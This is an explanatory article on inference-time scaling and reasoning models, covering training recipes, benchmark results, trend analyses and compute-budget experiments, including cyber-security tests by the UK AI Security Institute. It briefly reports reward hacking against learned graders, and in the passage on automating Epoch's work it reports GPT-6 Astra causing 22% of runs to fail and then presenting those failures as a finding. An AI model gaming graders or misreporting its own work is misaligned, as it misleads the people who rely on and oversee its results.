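# Inference-time scaling and reasoning models as a safety concern

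## How reasoning models work and why they raised concern

Inference-time scaling, also called test-time compute scaling, means improving an AI model's results by using more computing power while it answers a question. It became central to AI development in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose sharply over the following months. This concerned safety researchers partly because skill in science and programming is relevant to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They were also concerned because, if a model's ability depends on how much computing power its user applies, tests before release cover only the amounts that the testers tried.

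### From pre-training to reasoning

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes computing power, or "compute". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for one common design, each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A model that writes fifty times as much before answering therefore needs roughly fifty times as much compute, or more.

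Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from some 30 countries, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to the report, progress came largely from making training runs bigger for about a decade.

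A reasoning model goes through a further stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team took a pre-trained model and gave it problems that a computer can mark, such as a sum with one right answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward, as did laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If r is the reward for one answer, its "advantage" is

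A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right, and count only the reward for correctness. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the algorithm has nothing to prefer and the problem is wasted, which is why the method needs a base model that already succeeds now and then.

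The answers of this experimental model, R1-Zero, grew steadily to thousands of tokens during training, even though length was not rewarded. The intermediate text, called the chain of thought, came to include checks, changes of mind and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Length and accuracy both jumped when the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run. Over the whole run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

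This training method works best when a computer can check the answer. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek's team chose not to use a second neural network as the grader because they had seen models learn to get high scores from such graders without being right, a failure known as reward hacking. The final model, R1, needed further rounds of more conventional training.

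### One long attempt or many

Extra compute at inference can go into one longer attempt or into more attempts. In the first approach, called serial scaling, the chain of thought gets longer, and later steps can use or correct earlier ones. Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's produces models that do this unprompted. Repeatedly asking a finished model to revise its answer is a much weaker method. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a review of earlier work that found no demonstration that an off-the-shelf model gives better answers by revising this way than by starting afresh several times. The revisions tend to return to the same answer.

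Parallel inference-time scaling means making many separate attempts at the same question. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and k at 50, coverage is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

Real coverage is usually lower than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model solves half the questions 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each question will solve only about half of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solved an average problem from the MATH mathematics test 27% of the time. The formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the measured coverage was 61%,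 because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The second difficulty, which is bigger in practice, is picking the right answer from all the attempts. One option is to take the most common answer. This kind of vote needs no outside help, but if only 5% of attempts are right, it works only when no single wrong answer is more common than that. If one particular mistake turns up in 10% of attempts, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose that mistake. Brown and colleagues ran the same Llama model up to 10,000 times per MATH problem. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best of their methods for choosing an answer, which included voting, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

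The other option is a checker, and a good one brings real gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults that come with automatic tests, Brown and colleagues raised another model's success rate from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But a checker that passes some wrong answers limits the success rate. Suppose it passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system submits one of the passed answers at random. By Iyengar's formula, the success rate then cannot exceed tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a single attempt is right, however many attempts the model makes. If the 5% model has a checker that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty, its success rate cannot exceed 51%, well below the 92% from the coverage formula.

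OpenAI ran into the same problem at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A version of o1 specialised for the contest generated 10,000 candidate solutions per problem, but the rules allowed only 50 submissions for each. Choosing 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average, while OpenAI's hand-built selection procedure scored 213. Submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so the system had generated good enough solutions for a gold medal but could not identify them. OpenAI's next model, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit, using a much simpler selection rule. Part of the reason seems to be that o3 had learned to check its solutions within a single attempt, by writing a slow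 but simple program and comparing its output with that of the faster one.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, opens with two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME when it gives a single answer per question. Accuracy rises steadily with compute during reinforcement learning in one chart and with compute during inference in the other.

The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a "steady" rise means that accuracy gains the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If accuracy follows a + b·log10(C), where C is the compute per question, then going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds b percentage points, as does going from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Each equal gain takes about ten times as much compute as the last. The line must flatten somewhere, since no score can pass 100%. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning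 benchmark, similarly said at the time that linear gains in accuracy took exponentially more compute.

Making many attempts in parallel also raised o1's score. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without reasoning training, the 64-attempt vote raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. So most of the jump between the two models came from how OpenAI had trained o1, and the extra compute at inference helped because of that training.

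### The results of late 2024

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) records the charts from the broadcast, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists the scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is the primary account of o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and unfamiliar to machines.

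| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.4% | 83.3% | 96.7% | OpenAI; Willison |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 78.0% | 87.7% | OpenAI; Willison |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,673 | 2,727 | OpenAI; Willison |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 5% | 32% | 75.7% and 87.5% | ARC Prize; Willison |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 2% for the best earlier model | as left | 25.2% | Neowin |

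The figures in the table are less comparable than they look. The AIME and GPQA scores for GPT-4o and o1 are based on the most common answer among 64 attempts, and the December charts showed those o1 scores beside o3's without labeling them that way. The same charts listed o1's Codeforces rating as 1,891, well above the 1,673 reported in September. Still, o3's rating is more than 800 points above the higher o1 figure, a gain that is hard to attribute only to how OpenAI ran the test.

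ARC-AGI is the most informative case because ARC Prize published how much compute o3 used. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times the compute, so the score rose by a little over five percentage points for each tenfold increase. Dividing the published token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra compute went entirely to running more attempts in parallel. The estimated price rose from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

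The FrontierMath result deserves the most caution. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the broadcast that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The research institute Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%. The released model was a different version and used less compute. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. The 25% is best taken as an upper limit for one high-compute configuration, though even 10% was about five times the previous best score.

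Longer chains of thought and more attempts also take time. In everyday use, o1 paused for seconds, sometimes minutes, before it replied. It took longer on harder material. ARC Prize needed 70 hours to run o1 on 400 puzzles, an average of ten minutes each, while GPT-4o finished them in 30 minutes, or less than five seconds each. The two o3 runs took 1.3 and 13.8 minutes a puzzle. In February 2026, Clare and colleagues listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By late 2026, systems of AI agents, models that use tools and carry out many steps with little supervision, were working on single projects for days.

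### How the International AI Safety Report responded

Writing of the first International AI Safety Report (2025) ended on 5 December 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note before publication in January. He wrote that using more computing power per problem might help overcome earlier limits of AI models, and that the trends behind o3 "could have profound implications for AI risks". He reasoned that earlier advances in science and programming had brought more evidence of cyber and biological risk, so another large advance was a reason to reassess those risks, along with loss of control and effects on jobs. He added that the same abilities could help with defence.

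Bengio also wrote in the note that there was "no evidence yet about o3's real world impacts", and no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He was relying on test scores that OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier, for a model the public could not yet use.

With more evidence available by October 2025, *First Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) attributed the year's gains primarily to training in step-by-step reasoning and to extra computing power at inference, "rather than simply training larger models". For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in over 100 fields, had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26%. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues still saw a role for pre-training, noting that the four largest training runs to date had all produced models published in 2025. Trend data would be needed to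 tell whether progress as a whole sped up, even if the main driver of the gains is known.

Clare and colleagues also reported that reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% in one study when researchers reworded the questions, and that success rates on realistic office work remained low. They still saw new difficulties for biological security, cyber security and human oversight, and noted that several developers had added safeguards as a precaution.

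Clare and colleagues made a more important point for safety testing in the February 2026 report. The performance of reasoning systems depends partly on compute at inference, so their "effective capabilities can change after initial development". A user with a larger budget can get results that evaluators never saw, even from the same weights they tested. Setting an upper limit on what a model can do was already hard when o1 launched. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had with them, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI o1*, a forum post from the launch.

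## What trends across released models show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether overall AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it covers.

### Four measures and eight curves

The broadest of the four measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI built the other two measures, one from several mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

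Merging tests of different difficulty takes a statistical model. In the mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Because many models have taken the same tests, a hard new test ends up on the same scale as an easy old one. The ECI does much the same with whole benchmarks, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Its units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

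Epoch AI's researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time in years.

| Curve | Form | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | Constant, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
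| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. They also dropped individual observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only models that set a record.

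Across the ECI, the time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, but they lead to very different forecasts. The split's two straight lines imply a faster but constant pace, while the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. The choice of the reasoning split also involved some hindsight, since the researchers already knew about reasoning models.

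On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real change. WeirdML V2 is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration.

### The size of the change

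Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record ECI score was rising by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 6 points a year means the time horizon doubles every ten months, and 14 points means it doubles about every four.

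The jump itself was smaller than it might appear from late-2024 scores. On the day OpenAI previewed o1, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

Pairs of models that share the same pre-training allow a cleaner comparison. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pre-trained model, scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scores 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the other. Both gains are about six points and came without new pre-training, which is good evidence that the reasoning method produced them.

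The steeper slope is harder to attribute. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so there is no comparison group after that date. The 14 points a year therefore include the effects of any other improvements, such as larger training runs and better data.

The pace may have increased again with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a score of 174. The September trend line projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range.

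Part of the excess may come from changes in the scale. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change old scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October, Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and in the November newsletter GPT-6 Astra's was 169. Shifts of two or three points matter when Fable 5.2 is only six points above the trend line. A fair test would refit the trend to the November data and include several later models.

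### When the trend changed, and why

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause of faster progress. It fitted two connected lines to the data, and in the best fit the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15 on 8 April 2024, five months before o1. Refitting the lines to random resamplings of the data gave a 90% interval for that date of March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which also ends before o1. METR's time horizons showed a similar but smaller acceleration in October 2024.

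Part of the conflict comes from fitting two lines that must meet, which cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then climb faster, the best fit tends to put the bend some months earlier, so that the steeper line can reach the new level in time. For example, the two lines from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, when extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

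The date of one model may also have mattered. The earlier Epoch AI dataset lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. The newer dataset lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The earlier analysis seems to have given a May date to a score that Google reached only in September.

Models without long reasoning improved faster in 2024 than in 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 11 points in the following year. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain by several points either way, but progress over the two years, which averaged 6 points a year, was probably slow in the first and fast in the second. Developers may have begun to use more reinforcement learning before they released models with long chains of thought, but they publish too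 little about their training to confirm it.

Epoch AI acknowledges that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other. Trend data alone therefore cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI also cautions that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single breakpoint would imply.

Some critics doubt that the underlying pace of progress changed, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, new benchmarks in the ECI leaned towards mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models, and separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of steps that must all succeed, so small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve the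 chance of finishing. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 36% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration once the best models had mastered the short tasks. If so, the ECI and the time horizon share a measurement artefact, and their agreement does not independently confirm that progress accelerated.

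The statistical model behind the ECI adjusts for the difficulty and sharpness of each benchmark, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. If they don't, the trend can bend for reasons unrelated to the AI models. This is a serious objection to any precise claim about the pace of progress. It is a weaker objection to the claim that there was a jump, because the jump also appears on single tests that stayed the same, such as the 2024 AIME, where o1 far outscored GPT-4o.

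### Gains from training and gains from spending

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate what a reasoning model gains from better training and what it gains from writing more. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built the first from the second. For each test, Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own, shorter length. This gap is the gain from better training, and the rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

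| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the gain to training and half to longer output, partly by testing the reasoning model with its thinking mode off. Ord objects that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so the half credited to training includes some of the benefit of longer output.

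As with o1, the extra length helps largely because of the training, so the 28 points on MATH depend on both length and training. Ord's result is more informative about cost, because a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the extra tokens every time the model runs. On MATH, the chains of thought were up to 30 times as long. The evidence comes from one pair of models and three tests in mathematics and science, and as Ord notes, it does not show what a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would do.

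If Ord is right, forecasts need to specify an inference budget. The ECI uses scores obtained at whatever output length testers allowed, and time horizons also depend on the token budget. If each equal gain takes several times as many tokens, the trend can continue only while tokens get cheaper or users pay more per task. Progress in the capabilities people can afford to use could then slow before progress in record scores does. Ord also argues that recurring costs change the policy response to AI.

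Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether higher scores require longer runs. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, relays measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 led its index but generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. However, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than for Fable 5.1 and output up to 30% faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75. Newer models can therefore get better results in less time, though time is an imperfect guide to compute because faster hardware also shortens it.

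### The slowdown that did not appear

In May 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason why progress in reasoning might slow. Reinforcement learning for reasoning at first used little compute compared with pre-training, so developers could increase it tenfold within months. Epoch AI expected it to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

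The ECI does not show that slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model in the data released between then and mid-August beat Fable 5's 162.5, while the trend line rose to 164.5. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have since scored above the trend line. The forecast may still have been right about training compute, for which developers rarely publish figures. Better training methods, larger pre-training runs or more inference could have kept the scores rising.

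### How general the gains are

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much, because developers targeted these two fields and computers can easily check the answers. Progress is uneven even within these fields. On separate indices, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

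In mathematics, the gains now extend to research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the proof's 17 million lines for a proof-checking program, and that mathematicians certified it within a day. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists the company appointed affirmed the computer-checked version.

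These problems had no known solutions for a model to memorise, so the results are much stronger evidence of reasoning ability than contest scores are. But formal proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check. These results show AI's progress in a field that suits reinforcement learning, and are weaker evidence about fields that lack a reliable checker. It is also unclear how much of the success came from extra inference and how much from better training or human guidance.

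For other kinds of work, there is less evidence and the results are less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards the authors would apply to an employee's work, and a person would have needed to correct the output on every task. The models did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

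These results describe a level of ability at one organisation and do not show whether such work is improving more slowly than mathematics. One sign of improvement is that Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A follow-up that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that led the ECI, and none met the employee standard.

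## What experiments that vary the computing budget show

Experiments can separate the effect of a larger budget from other changes, which trends across released models can't do. Researchers keep the model and the tasks the same, vary how many tokens the model may use on each task, and plot the score against the budget. This line is called a capability curve.

### How the experiments work

Researchers don't need a separate run for every budget. They can run the model once per task with a high limit and note how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. If run i succeeds after κᵢ tokens, the score at any smaller budget t is

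S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / (total number of runs)

Suppose a model makes ten runs. Three succeed within 1 million tokens, two more within 10 million, and one after 40 million, so the success rate rises from 30% to 50% to 60% as the token budget grows. A tester who stopped each run at 10 million tokens would report 50% and count the slowest success as a failure. If the success rate is still rising at the cut-off, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

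*Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from METR, points out a weakness of plotting a whole curve of performance against budget from one long run. An agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently from one that expects to continue for hours. It might hurry and do better at 1 million tokens than the long run suggests, in which case the curve exaggerates the benefit of a larger budget.

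A single score is sufficient when performance levels off at a small computing budget. METR's original time-horizon study relied on this, giving models enough tokens for their performance to plateau.

### Cyber tasks

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that recent models' scores on cyber security tasks no longer levelled off at the usual token budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much higher limits, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. No model can process that much text at once, so the software periodically replaced older parts of the record with a summary, a technique called compaction. Newer models kept improving with the higher limits, while older ones gained less. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage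 points, the same logarithmic pattern as in OpenAI's o1 chart.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. The suite has 70 to 80 tasks in AISI's later analyses, so 8% is roughly six tasks. These tasks matter disproportionately because they tend to be the hardest.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from mid-2026, measures how the budget affects time horizons. It uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

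Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the lower budget still doubled every 4.7 months, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

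The 14-hour figure is rough, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. To estimate a horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. Without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons at all, according to another AISI post quoted in METR's note.

The effect seems to arise mainly because long tasks take more tokens. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the number of tokens in the successful run that used the fewest with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long took between 1.6 and 2 times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On one exercise that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

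Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI runs are getting more expensive. Models may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be getting more expensive relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. AISI's results look mostly like the first. In the March tests, an average run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, far below a specialist's pay for a day or two. Ord's concern about recurring costs therefore has limited force for these tasks at these budgets. Testers pay more than users because they have to run many tasks several times each.

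### Mathematics, software and general knowledge

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method beyond cyber security. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same software and instructions. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit above the top of the usual range.

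| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
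| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains are small mostly because many public software tests already allow several million tokens. Scores on those tests therefore already include most of the improvement that AISI measured when going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which raised software scores by about 25%. The two large gains came where the usual budgets were smaller, and they varied by about 10 points either way between models. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

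Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from repeated guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave it credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. Later submissions added 25 points to the score with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide this feedback or pick out the right submission. The same selection problem limited o1 in the programming olympiad. In programming and cyber security, the task itself often provides feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests, so the high-budget scores there are closer to what a user could get.

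Newer models made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one model generation to the next into reach (how many tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Across the five benchmarks and AISI's cyber suite, reach improved on all six, reliability on all except HealthBench, and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving at higher budgets.

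Newer models also gained less from dividing the same budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse that way than with one long attempt. This suggests that newer models are better at continuing a single line of work. However, AISI also reports that they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Neither AISI nor McFadyen and colleagues tested the models of late 2026. The newest model in their data is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April. The gains for current models could be larger or smaller.

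### Where more computing did not help

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but the models hardly used the extra budget, so the result doesn't establish that more thinking fails to improve medical advice. Almost every run stopped automatically because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. When McFadyen and colleagues instead split the budget among ten fresh attempts and counted the best, the share of conversations that reached a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore produce better answers than they reached by continuing from their first one, but a patient would have no easy way to tell which of the ten was best. The scores may also have levelled off because of limits in the automatic grader or in the models' medical knowledge.

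Reasoning most clearly can't help when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without web search or other sources. They increased the amount of reasoning, using each model's effort setting where it had one. Most models showed no consistent gain. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting and was no more accurate. The main exceptions were two Gemini models, which improved at first because the lowest budgets cut them off before they had finished reasoning.

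For several models, longer reasoning produced more wrong answers. On one set of questions, the share that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. Models could decline to answer, but some did so less often when they reasoned for longer. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on that set were on questions it had declined with shorter reasoning. In one example, it began with a tentative date, made up supporting details, and gave a wrong answer fairly confidently.

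Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little improvement. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from anything else. If training left no trace of such a fact in the model's weights, more reasoning can't recover it, because the model has only the question and its weights to draw on. This argument applies to current models as much as to those of 2025. It doesn't apply to facts that follow from others the model knows, or to models that can search the web, since a larger budget can let them find new information.

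Longer reasoning can also make a model worse at questions it would otherwise get right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on tasks designed to bring this out. One task describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. When the distraction was mathematical, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it worked examples largely fixed the problem.

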